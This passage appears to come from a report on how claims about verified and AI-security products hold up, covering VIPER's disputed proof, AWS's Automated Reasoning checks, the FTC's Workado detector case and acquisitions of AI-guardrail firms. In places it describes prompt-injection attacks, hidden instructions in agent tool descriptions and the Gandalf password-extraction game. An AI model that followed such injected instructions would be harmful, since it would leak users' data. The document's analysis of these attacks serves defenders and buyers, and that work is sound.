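Cohn's main warning is that a proof connects two descriptions, so no proof can cover a physical chip or the intention in a designer's head, which aren't descriptions. Cohn wanted anyone who called a device "verified" to say which levels of description the proof connected, which features it left out and what conditions it assumed. A second piece of promotional material had described the gate-level design as "proven to conform" to the specification. Cohn wrote that this could be called a false claim, and that relying on such statements as assurances against design failure could have catastrophic results.

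NASA commissioned Brock and Hunt, of the Texas company Computational Logic, to review the work. They interviewed both British teams in April 1989 and found gaps in the specification as well as the proofs. The specification's top level left out several safety features, including the external reset and the way the chip stops if its memory doesn't respond, so even a complete proof would have left them unchecked.

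The specification also didn't explain what addition means. According to the informal description, VIPER stops if the result of a signed addition is too large, but the formal specification never mentions signed numbers. A programmer couldn't have used it to prove that a VIPER program adds two signed numbers correctly. Brock and Hunt concluded that the claims of formal verification were "unfounded".

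Hunt had verified a processor of his own design, and the review often compares VIPER unfavourably with that processor's successor, which is a reason to read the comparisons with some care. But Cohn, whose work RSRE had paid for, agreed with Brock and Hunt that nobody had formally proved the gate-level design correct.

### The lawsuit and the defence

In 1991 Charter Technologies sued the Ministry of Defence in the High Court. It alleged, among other things, that VIPER's design hadn't been proved to implement its specification correctly. Charter went into liquidation before the case was heard, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

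In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) saw a "fundamental disagreement about the meaning of 'proof'" in the controversy. Cohn and the NASA reviewers meant a complete chain of valid logical steps, while an engineer might use the word for a mixture of calculation, simulation and careful argument that leaves no reasonable doubt. At a trial, Charter would have had to explain its own brochure, and the judge could have decided the case on the licence terms or on Charter's losses without settling what "proof" meant.

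Kershaw defended VIPER in a foreword to the NASA review. Informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips had made him confident that the design was correct, though he accepted that nobody can strictly claim a proof of a physical device. He wrote that intelligent exhaustion might reject a correct circuit but should never accept a wrong one. RSRE had since replaced it with a more automatic method, which in August 1989 confirmed most of the gate-level design of a newer version, VIPER 1A. RSRE was also paying for a second, independent gate-level design in case the manufacturers' software had introduced faults.

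Brock and Hunt agreed with part of this. They thought the team had specified the chip's behaviour more thoroughly than ordinary engineering would have allowed, and the simulations had found design errors that RSRE considered almost impossible to find by conventional means. VIPER may well have been one of the most carefully checked processors on sale, and the brochure could truthfully have said so instead of claiming a proof.

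### Where bugs remain after a real proof

Later researchers did complete proofs of working software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). In each prototype, several servers store copies of the same data so the service can continue if one fails. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent when messages arrive late or machines crash. Programmers often make mistakes in such protocols.

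Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested it under difficult conditions and looked specifically for protocol errors, over more than eight months. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the theorem prover had crashed |
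| Interface with the network, disk and other unverified software | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely saved the new one |
| Protocols | 0 | None found |

The IronFleet bug most closely resembles VIPER's problems. The server filtered out duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. A bank using the altered program could pay a bill twice if a message were repeated. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but didn't consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved.

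Another bug resembles prompt injection. Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for them in users' data, so a user could hide extra commands inside an ordinary request.

The absence of protocol bugs is strong evidence for verification. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, and 12 concerned protocols. The totals aren't comparable, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users to report problems. Still, a verified component can break a proved property only if its code has a mistake and the specification or tools have a matching one, which should be rare.

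But nine of the 11 interface bugs could make servers crash or hang, and it matters little to a customer whether the proof covered the faulty line. One of those crashes occurred in code generated from a verified program, because the proof didn't cover the code's memory use.

Fonseca and colleagues concluded that developers can test the interface code thoroughly, because it usually ran to only a few hundred lines. A toolkit they built could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. An AI product's interface may be harder to test, because part of it is ordinary language.

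### How Amazon checks an answer against a policy

AWS sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks as part of its Bedrock guardrails. It compares a chatbot's answer with a written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, nearly all of them at AWS, explain how it works:

1. A language model reads the policy in pieces and translates it into variables and logical rules. Other software merges the pieces, and the customer can inspect, test and correct the result.
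2. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (what the chatbot claims).
3. The service compares the three translations. By default all three have to agree, or it reports that the translation is ambiguous.
4. A solver, which is a program that decides logical questions, checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules and the premises. If it does, the result is "Valid". If the conclusion contradicts them, the result is "Invalid". If it could be true or false, the result is "Satisfiable", and the solver gives an example of each.

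Only the last step is a proof. Language models translate in the first two steps, and the third step estimates how reliable the second is. Agreement among the models is useful evidence, but all three can mistranslate the same ambiguous sentence.

The proof can still be valuable. In one example, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and a chatbot says no. The ordinary senior price is $35.75, but the park also sells credit at a discount. Using credit cuts the senior discount to 25%, yet a senior who buys $15 of credit for $9 can get in for $35.34. Two versions of Claude from 2025 accepted the chatbot's wrong answer, but the solver found the cheaper combination and returned "Satisfiable".

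### What "up to 99%" could mean

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance". AWS also put the 99% figure in the title of *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), and was still using it in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*.

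A reader could take this to mean that the service recognises up to 99% of correct answers, or that up to 99% of its verdicts are right. An and colleagues measured both, along with two other rates. They ran 563 test cases three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions, using policies that no person had corrected:

| Question | Name of the measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many of all the decisions were something other than a wrong approval? | Soundness | 99.4% |
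| How many of the approved answers were correct? | Precision | 94.4% (169 of 179) |
| How many of the correct answers did the service approve? | Recall | 14.9% (169 of 1,131) |
| How many of all the decisions were right? | Accuracy | 42.4% |

Only soundness is above 99%, and a tool that never approved anything would score 100% on it. An and colleagues acknowledge that soundness favors cautious tools, so they also report recall. They chose soundness because their customers wanted to know how often a request would end in a wrong approval, and because a false promise to a customer can cost a company far more than passing a question to staff.

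That is a reasonable design choice for a bank, but "99% accuracy" doesn't describe it. The advertised figure may refer to soundness or come from another test with better policies. A preprint of the paper appeared in November 2025, three months after the launch.

The result would look better with a more reliable chatbot. About a third of the answers in the test were wrong. If only 5% were wrong and the service's error rates stayed the same, then for every thousand answers it would approve about 142 correct ones and one wrong one, so more than 99% of its approvals would be right. It would also leave about 808 correct answers unapproved.

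Several hours of human correction on Ryanair's refund policy also helped. Afterward, the service approved 45.5% of correct answers, up from 25%, and made no wrong approvals. But the test included only 18 answers that the service should have refused, so the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as about 15%. Some of the test questions had also been used during the corrections.

Customers can send a rejected answer back to the chatbot with the solver's feedback. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is slow for a live conversation. Outsiders can't easily repeat the main experiment, because AWS hasn't released its modified test data.

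AWS makes more careful claims in its technical documentation than in its advertising. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that accuracy depends on the translation, and that a "Valid" result applies only to what the policy's variables capture. In its example, a student says they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether the note is fake, the service might approve the statement. The service also does not protect against prompt injection, and it reports its findings without blocking anything, so the customer's own software has to act on them.

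The marketing article *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) promises "full coverage at a fraction of the cost of manual QA". By contrast, the research paper, which Buliani also co-wrote, warns that tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions can be hard to translate without human help. The service can check every answer a chatbot gives, but only against the rules that were successfully translated.

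### A valid proof from a wrong rule

Ryanair's policy starts with a rule that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated aren't entitled to a refund. It later lists exceptions, including one for passengers the airline refused to let board. In the experiment, the first translation turned both passages into rules but didn't mark the second as an exception to the first. The two rules contradicted each other, so the service rejected a correct answer as "Impossible", and the researchers could find and fix the problem.

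A translation that missed the exception altogether would be more dangerous. Suppose a passenger was denied boarding and the chatbot says they can't have a refund:

```
Rule:        If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel,
             the passenger gets no refund.
Premises:    The flight operated.
             The passenger did not travel.
             The airline denied boarding.
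Conclusion:  The passenger gets no refund.
```

The conclusion follows from the rule and the first two premises, so the solver returns "Valid". All three language models may well produce the same translation, since the question is clear. Every step of the logic is correct, but the passenger still loses money they are owed. Once someone adds the exception and the rule that grants a refund, the solver will return "Invalid" for the same answer.

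The solver worked correctly, so a better one wouldn't help. The only way to find the error is to compare the rule with the policy. AWS provides a report that links each rule to its source sentences and scores how well the translation covers the document, but someone who knows the policy still has to look for what is missing.

Researchers haven't found a reliable way to automate this comparison. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of methods for translating language into logic, calls checking the meaning "an open challenge". *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that it's difficult even in mathematics with a trusted translation to compare against. The obvious test, whether a prover can derive each statement from the other, can pass statements with different meanings. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many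 primes" are both provable, so each follows trivially from the other. As provers improve, more unrelated pairs pass this test.

### Publishing the assumptions

The seL4 project maintains an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware) with a machine-checked proof of correctness. It publishes a list of the proof's assumptions, including that the hardware works as specified and that the start-up code and a small amount of hand-written low-level code are correct. The project also warns that devices with direct access to memory could undermine the guarantee, and that its proofs don't rule out leaks through timing.

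A list of a proof's assumptions doesn't make them true, but it lets an engineer check each one against their own equipment. Charter's customers read the brochure, not the technical reports that contained VIPER's assumptions.

A short announcement can also describe a proof precisely. In 2025, researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and the company lowRISC completed a proof for a processor called CHERIoT-Ibex. Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox* reports that the proof checks that, for any stream of instructions, the processor performs the same memory operations as its formal specification. This claim is narrower and much more informative than "the chip is proved correct". The announcement *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex*, carried by Design & Reuse, adds that nobody should rely on a single verification technique.

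### Wording for a product claim

A vendor can cover the four parts of a guarantee, and what lies outside it, in a few sentences:

> We have proved that [component and version] has [property], as defined in [published specification], for [inputs or attackers covered]. The proof assumes [conditions]. It does not cover [excluded parts]. We tested those parts separately, with [results, including the number of cases].

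For VIPER in 1989, the claim might have read:

> A machine-checked proof shows that two high-level descriptions of VIPER agree on how it processes instructions. The proof assumes that nobody resets the chip and that its memory responds. It does not cover arithmetic or the gate-level design, which we checked by simulation and engineering review.

And for Automated Reasoning checks:

When the service returns "Valid", a solver has proved that the translated answer follows from the translated policy. Language models produce both translations, and either may be wrong. In our test on uncorrected policies, 10 of 179 approvals were wrong, and the service approved 15% of the correct answers.

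## Advertising a research model's accuracy: the Workado case

Vendors advertise accuracy percentages more often than proofs. The best-documented problem with advertising a research score involves Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, which sold a tool for spotting text written by AI. The tool isn't a security product, but it reached the market the same way as many injection detectors. Researchers published a retrained language model, and a company charged for access to it.

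The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, investigated Workado and published what it found. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them.

### The students' detector

Nicolai Thorer Sivesind and Andreas Bentzen Winje wrote a bachelor's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology on detecting machine-written academic text. Their project page on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, lists 12 detectors. They trained three versions of each of four existing language models, one on Wikipedia introductions, one on research abstracts and one on a mixture of the two.

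Workado used the model called "roberta-academic-detector". The students had made it by training RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on 20,000 abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Its accuracy on abstracts it hadn't seen before was 98.2%, which is the share of all texts, human and AI-written, that it classified correctly.

The students also tested the detector on other kinds of text, where it did much worse. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, its best accuracy on a mix of human-written and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The students posted these results online too.

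### The advertisement

Workado aimed its detector mainly at marketers, advertisers, students and other writers. A customer pasted in text, and the tool highlighted each sentence red, orange or green, depending on how "robotic" it sounded. Limited use was free. From September 2023 to August 2024, Workado also offered unlimited use and rewrite suggestions for $49 a month.

The FTC alleged that Workado hadn't built, trained or adjusted the model, and hadn't tested it on the text its customers submitted. The company took its figure from the students' results on abstracts. A good deal changed on the way to the advertisement:

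| | The students' work | Workado's advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Research abstracts | Blog posts, Wikipedia, essays "and more" |
| AI systems whose writing it learned to detect | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and others |
| Accuracy on research abstracts | 98.2% | 98.3%, presented as its accuracy on any text |
| Accuracy on non-academic text | 74.5% at best | Not mentioned |
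| AI-written non-academic text detected | 53.2% | Not mentioned |

In one advertisement, Workado even presented false positives as a strength, boasting that its detector was so good "it will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". If flagging a person's writing as AI counts as a success, it's unclear what the 98% accuracy figure was supposed to measure.

The students had published a more suitable model on the same page. They had trained this mixed RoBERTa detector on Wikipedia introductions as well as abstracts, so part of Workado's description would have been true of it. Its F1 score was 99.7% on the Wikipedia texts and 82.9% on the abstracts, but nobody had tested it on marketing copy either.

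### Accuracy and detection rate

The 74.5% accuracy covers every text in the test, while the 53.2% detection rate covers only the AI-written ones. Together they allow an estimate of how accurately the detector classified human writing.

Suppose the students ran it on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI-written ones. With a detection rate of 53.2%, it would have caught 532 of the AI-written texts. With an accuracy of 74.5%, it would have classified 1,490 of the 2,000 texts correctly. The other 958 correct answers (1,490 − 532) must be human texts, so it would have classified 95.8% of the human texts correctly and wrongly flagged 42.

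The 95.8% is an inference that assumes both percentages came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, which the FTC doesn't specify. If only 40% of the texts were AI-written, the figure would be 88.7%. If both percentages came from one test, at most about 54% of its texts were AI-written. With a higher share, the detector would have had to classify more human texts correctly than the test contained.

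The table compares the two kinds of text with a coin toss, again with 1,000 human and 1,000 AI-written texts:

| | Research abstracts | Non-academic text (inferred) | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written texts caught | 997 | 532 | 500 |
| Human texts wrongly flagged | 33 | 42 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% | 50% |
| Share of flagged texts that are AI-written | 96.8% | 92.7% | 50% |

On this estimate, the detector lost accuracy mostly by missing AI writing. Its flags were still nearly as reliable as they were on abstracts, at least when half the texts were AI-written. Its clean results were much less reliable, because AI had written 468 of the 1,426 texts it would have passed as human, or about a third.

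This affects customers differently. A marketer checking whether their own AI-written copy will pass as human submits only AI-written text, so only the detection rate matters, and 53.2% is barely better than a coin toss. The FTC's complaint makes that comparison for this kind of customer, and for them it is fair. A teacher whose students mostly write their own essays would do far better with the detector than with a coin, which would accuse half the class. But when cheating is rare, a larger share of the detector's flags are false.

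### How 53% became "accuracy"

When the FTC announced the proposed settlement in April 2025, its press release gave the detector's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" as 53%. That was the detection rate, and the best accuracy in the complaint was 74.5%. The legal news service Law360 repeated the error in *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025). The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) correctly applies the 53% only to non-academic text that AI had written.

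The privacy group EPIC (2025) made a similar slip in its comments on the settlement. It cited a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis, which the vendor marketed at "76-83% accuracy" and a later study put at 63%. Those figures actually measure how often the algorithm scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. EPIC also reports that the algorithm missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, a figure that a hospital could use more directly.

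Even the 53.2% figure is probably not the detector's accuracy on marketing copy. The only non-academic texts on the students' project page are Wikipedia introductions, with AI versions written by GPT-3, a model older than any that Workado named. The detector might have done better or worse on an advertisement written by ChatGPT. The FTC didn't have to determine that, because its case was that Workado had no good evidence for the 98% claim.

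### Why publishing the limits wasn't enough

The students had been open about their model. They put "academic" in its name, described its training data and posted the bad results along with the good ones, but none of this reached Workado's customers.

The project page labels the academic detectors' scores "in-domain", meaning the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. Without that label, 98% looks like a general result. The page gives these detectors' scores only for abstracts and links to another site for the full measurements. For the mixed detectors, it lists the scores on all three collections of text side by side, which makes the drop on abstracts easy to see. Researchers who publish a model could list every version's scores this way, with the worst relevant result next to the best. A company could still ignore the worst result, but it would have a harder time claiming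 that it hadn't known about it.

Workado could have found the problem cheaply by collecting 500 pieces of marketing copy from before ChatGPT existed, generating 500 more with each AI system named in its advertisement, and counting the detector's errors. With 500 texts, the margin of error on a detection rate near 53% is about 4.4 percentage points, small enough to rule out 98%.

A high score across many kinds of text is possible. Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* that several teams in a contest detected over 99% of AI-written texts from many subjects and models, with a false positive rate of 5%. But such results may not last. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found that trained detectors do well on the AI models they learned from but transfer unevenly between generations of models, so an accuracy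 figure from 2023 would need to be retested by 2024.

### Competent and reliable evidence

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Before a company makes a factual claim about how well its product works, it needs a reasonable basis for that claim. The FTC therefore only had to show that Workado lacked evidence for the 98% figure when it published it, not that the detector was less accurate than that.

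The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires "competent and reliable evidence" for any future claim about how well Workado's tools detect AI-generated content. This means tests, research or other expert evidence. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated it objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as giving accurate results. Where experts in the field would expect scientific evidence, the company needs tests, analyses, research or studies.

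The evidence also has to be good, plentiful and recent enough to show that the claim is true "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". This last condition rules out picking the best score. The students' test may have been competent evidence about abstracts, and Workado could probably have advertised "98% accurate on research abstracts written by ChatGPT". But it couldn't use that test to support a claim about blog posts written by Claude, especially when the students had also published much worse results on non-academic text.

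The company needs adequate evidence each time it repeats a claim. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* takes this to mean that Workado must repeat its tests and update its software whenever it makes a claim. But the order doesn't require updates, and it would allow an older test that is still good evidence. In practice, a claim to detect "ChatGPT" probably needs a new test whenever ChatGPT changes much.

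### What the order requires

The FTC finalized the order on 21 August 2025. Workado paid nothing, but it had to email its subscribers to explain the settlement, send the agency compliance reports for several years, and keep the evidence behind its claims, including any results that contradict them. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

EPIC had asked the FTC to require independent testing, since ordinary customers can't check an AI tool for themselves. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, another advocacy group, made the same request and also asked that Workado publish its tools' effectiveness on its website. The FTC declined, replying that independent tests can count as evidence and that the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint.

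In May 2025 the FTC described a provision that would have required Workado to post a summary of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, although its first section still refers to one by name. The FTC told both groups that it was issuing the order "without any modifications", so the May description may have been based on an earlier draft. The order lets the FTC demand to see Workado's evidence but gives customers no such right.

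### Whether the order still stands

The FTC's online legal library lists the Workado order as approved and mentions no withdrawal, though the entry is undated. The order's survival was not guaranteed, because the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review all its past orders and change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

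In December 2025, the FTC cancelled the first of these orders, which was against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, the agency concluded that the original complaint hadn't described a violation of Section 5. *No More Rytr's Block*, an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, counted more reopened orders in 2025 than in any earlier year and warned that "little should be considered safe".

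The Workado order looks safer than the Rytr order, which the FTC cancelled. The FTC had pursued Rytr over what customers might do with its tool, but it pursued Workado over the company's own claims. The leadership that later cancelled the Rytr order approved Workado's unanimously, a month after the AI Action Plan came out. The agency has also kept bringing cases about false claims. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 in total. The FTC alleged that they had falsely presented their "Active Listening" marketing service as AI-powered eavesdropping on consumers.

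### Claims about security products

Two earlier cases are closer to the security market. In November 2024 the FTC sued Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools and stadiums. The agency alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts, which helps a buyer more than an email notice does.

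The following month, the FTC acted against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software. The company had claimed that its software was free of racial and gender bias and had been trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the images came from only about 100,000 people, so that, as with Workado, the training data was narrower than the company had made it sound. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* notes that the action was supported by Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the agency when it later approved the Workado order.

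The EU has a comparable rule in its 2006 directive on misleading and comparative advertising, which protects businesses. Courts or authorities can require an advertiser to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. Britain's advertising code requires companies to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them, and it covers advertisements aimed at businesses. The Advertising Standards Authority can have a misleading advertisement withdrawn but can't fine the company. Since April 2025, Britain's competition regulator has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, but it can't use that power against a company for misleading a business customer.

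### Why business buyers are less protected

Section 5 can protect a hospital that buys a guardrail, because it isn't limited to individuals. Many of Workado's customers were marketers. But the case against Workado depended on two things that a buyer of security software often won't have.

Workado made its claims on a public website, where the FTC could capture them. A guardrail vendor may give its most impressive figure in a sales meeting or a confidential slide deck, where a regulator won't see it unless somebody complains. The model behind Workado's tool was also public, so anyone could compare the advertisement with the students' results. If a vendor trains its own guardrail and keeps the test results private, outsiders may have no results to compare with its claims.

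The hospital also can't sue under the FTC Act, which only the FTC can enforce. Another federal law, the Lanham Act, lets competitors sue if false advertising harms them, but the Supreme Court explained in 2014 that it doesn't protect a business misled by a supplier into buying a poor product. The hospital would have to rely on state law or its contract. Software contracts commonly disclaim promises made outside the written terms and limit what the vendor must pay. Courts may also expect a large organisation to have read the terms and tested the product, even if it had no staff who could do so.

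A hospital is also unlikely to notice that it has a case. A writer can see straight away when a detector flags their own work, but if a guardrail misses a prompt injection, the stolen email goes out, and it may take months for anyone to connect the leak with a percentage advertised in a brochure.

A buyer can make up for some of this in the contract. The terms should include the vendor's detection rate and false positive rate, along with the version, settings and kind of traffic they apply to. They should also let the buyer cancel if the product does clearly worse in an agreed test.

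The record-keeping section of the Workado order is a good guide to what else to ask for:

- the test data, or a description of where it came from and how much of it was harmless
- the steps the vendor took to keep training examples out of the test
- the reasons for thinking that the test resembles the buyer's own traffic
- the full counts of right and wrong answers for both attacks and harmless items

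The full counts would have exposed Workado's problem immediately, because anyone can calculate both the accuracy and the detection rate from them.

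## What happens to the research after an acquisition

A hospital that negotiates good terms with a small security company may be dealing with a new owner a year later. Cisco, which makes network equipment, completed its purchase of Robust Intelligence in October 2024. Snyk bought Invariant Labs in June 2025. That September, the security company Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, whose Guard product Waibl and colleagues had included in their comparison. All three buyers praised the research they were acquiring. Some of that research now reaches far more people, although other parts have gone months without an update.

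### Snyk and Invariant Labs

When it announced the purchase, Snyk (2025) presented Invariant's researchers as a major addition to Snyk Labs, its new research arm. It named four leaders: Marc Fischer, Luca Beurer-Kellner and the professors Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr. Snyk praised Guardrails, the rule engine for agents' actions, and mentioned Invariant's scanner for MCP servers, but did not promise to keep either open source. Invariant had released both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. When it launched Guardrails, Invariant said customers could trust it partly because the code was open for them to "inspect, audit and modify".

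The scanner, mcp-scan, looks for instructions that an attacker has hidden in a tool's description, which an agent reads before using the tool. It has done well since the sale. In January 2026 the code was still in Invariant's account on GitHub, a site for sharing software, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects. By April, Snyk had moved it to its own account and renamed it Agent Scan. Ecosyste.ms counted 595 changes to the code since the project began, 426 of them in the year to August 2026. The licence is still Apache 2.0, and the scanner now also checks "skills", which are packaged instructions for agents. It can find the components of 13 agent programs.

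Guardrails has had much less attention. In May 2026, almost a year after the sale, its download page still carried Invariant Labs' name, invited contributions and showed the faulty sample rule from the launch announcement. SourcePulse's *invariant by invariantlabs-ai* rated the project inactive in June and put the last change about three months earlier, while MeshKore's *invariant* dated the last activity to January.

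Snyk may have carried the idea behind Guardrails into another product. SC Media's *Snyk launches Evo Agentic Development Security to govern AI coding agents* (2026) describes software that controls which tools a coding agent uses and what it does with them, which is close to what Guardrails does. The article doesn't mention Guardrails, so a customer can't tell from it whether the two products share code.

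At least one founder kept working on the scanner. Beurer-Kellner submitted four of the 81 changes proposed in the year to August 2026, all four after the sale. Fischer has made the second-most changes of any contributor, but the figures don't include dates. Snyk has also continued to publish research, including a technical report on attacks through agent skills, released with version 0.4 of the scanner.

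### Lakera and the Gandalf data

Check Point paid $300 million for Lakera, a company of about 70 people (Ynetnews, *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features*). It promised to make Zurich its global research centre for AI security (SecurityBrief US, *Check Point acquires Lakera to create AI security centre in Zurich*, 2025) and praised Lakera's researchers for publishing papers. In October 2025, soon after the acquisition was announced, those researchers and the UK AI Security Institute published a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. It is unclear how many of the 70 people have stayed.

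By October 2026, Check Point was selling Lakera Guard as Check Point AI Guardrails. The product screens prompts and answers, as well as an agent's tool calls and the tools' descriptions and responses.

Lakera's most unusual asset was a game called Gandalf. Players try to talk a language model into revealing a secret password, and each level adds stronger defences. Players enter the password to advance, so the game records which attacks succeeded without anyone having to judge them. More than a million people have played, according to the software directory API Evangelist, and their attempts help train Lakera's detectors. Ynetnews reports that the collection contains more than 80 million attack data points and that Lakera also sold Gandalf as a service to large companies.

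Only a small part of this data is public. In January 2025, before the sale, Lakera's researchers released about 279,000 attacks with their paper *Gandalf the Red*. If each attack counts as one data point, that is about 0.35% of the 80 million. Check Point now controls the rest and can decide whether anyone else may study it, and the players who wrote the attacks for fun have no say in that decision.

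A detector trained on 80 million attacks may not protect a hospital's email. Gandalf's players attack a model directly, whereas Nate, the friendly stranger from the email contest, wrote to somebody else's assistant. Nearly all players are also trying to attack, so the game provides few examples of the ordinary messages that cause false alarms. To measure how much the private data helps, Check Point could run the same kind of comparison that would test Gray Swan's claims for its Arena attacks.

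### Cisco and Robust Intelligence

Cisco's plans were mostly about products. Its *Fortifying the future of security for AI* promised to integrate Robust Intelligence's technology into the company's cloud security service. SecurityWeek quotes Cisco as saying it would add the technology to its existing security and networking products to provide "unparalleled visibility into all of a customer's AI traffic".

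The Robust Intelligence name is gone, but Cisco describes the company as "at the core" of two successors: AI Defense, a commercial product that tests models and enforces guardrails, and Foundation AI, a research and development team. Cisco introduced the team in 2025 as experts who had joined through the acquisition, so at least some of the staff stayed until then. In April 2025, the team released an open-weight language model for security analysts. This research is useful, but it applies AI to ordinary security work, whereas Robust Intelligence was known for protecting AI systems.

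AI Defense runs on proprietary models, which Cisco updates with data from Talos, its threat intelligence group. In October 2026, Cisco open-sourced some related code, Project Quarry, under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture*. Quarry is a rule language for detecting attacks that span several steps of an agent's trace, and Cisco says AI Defense already uses it. Guardrails works on the same principle, so Quarry gives teams that want open rules for agents a newer option from a different company. There is no public evidence that Quarry came from Robust Intelligence's researchers.

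### What a larger owner can add

A spin-off might need years to find its first hundred customers, while Snyk had more than 4,500 when it bought Invariant. That figure covers all of Snyk's products, so it is the number of customers Invariant's tools could reach, not the number who use them. Public interest in the scanner has grown, and the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked it rose from 1,404 in January 2026 to 2,958 in August, though interest in agents was also growing generally.

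Larger companies also make formal commitments that few research groups could make. Check Point's *Terms of Service* sets a target of 99.5% monthly availability for its "AI Application Security" service, which allows about 3.6 hours of outage in a 30-day month. The target for most of its other services is at least 99.9%, which allows at most about 43 minutes. If Check Point misses either target, the customer can claim a few extra days of service.

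The scanner supports the argument that a buyer pays for maintenance, but Guardrails counts against it. Snyk has put its effort into the scanner, which helps companies inventory their agents and has a background mode that reports to Snyk's commercial platform.

Guardrails might not have done better on its own, since a small team can lose interest or run out of money even if nobody buys it. AI Sequrity stayed much closer to its founding research than most companies and then wound down. Vigil and MCP-Shield are open tools with no recorded sale. According to the Agent Security Index, Vigil's code last changed in January 2024 and MCP-Shield's in April 2025.

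The best argument for acquisition is the information that a large vendor can collect. SC Media reports that more than half of the developers in Snyk's data had MCP servers installed, and that one in 12 of those developers had a critical security problem. Snyk also found working attacks, including a poisoned security scanner. A university group would struggle to gather this information because it has no software on thousands of developers' computers.

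Outsiders receive only the summary. Snyk's contracts let it publish usage data if it combines it across customers or removes identifying details, which protects customers but makes the percentages hard to check. The contracts also bar Snyk from using one customer's submissions to train its generative AI models for everyone else. That is a sensible privacy rule, but it means an incident at one hospital won't automatically improve protection at another.

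### How many tools have changed hands

On 20 November 2026 the Agent Security Index listed 102 tools. It labelled 42 as open source and 28 as "acquired or parent-owned", though both labels are broader than they sound.

Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) explains how the directory counted its tools a month earlier, when it had 83. The directory counted 37 as open source, but 16 of those also had a commercial version, which may include features the open one lacks. The open-source label also doesn't show whether a tool is maintained. LLM Guard counts as open source even though its developers have archived it.

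In October, the directory recorded acquisitions for 23 tools. Six of these deals had only been announced, and two of the records referred to the same purchase. The directory kept two other ownership notes separate because they didn't describe acquisitions. One was for Agent Scan, whose code had moved to Snyk, and the other was for agentgateway, which a foundation hosts. By November, Agent Security Index's *MCP gateways & scanners* was labelling both tools "Acquired / parent".

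The count also misses some acquisitions. Cisco AI Defense doesn't have the label, although Cisco says a company it bought is at the product's core. The directory's label is apparently based on who owns a listed tool rather than where its technology came from.

About a quarter of the listed tools have changed owners. The share was higher among guardrails, at six of 16 in October. These numbers can't show whether acquisitions are becoming more frequent, because the directory grew from 78 tools to 102 in about a month.

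### Results that outsiders can't repeat

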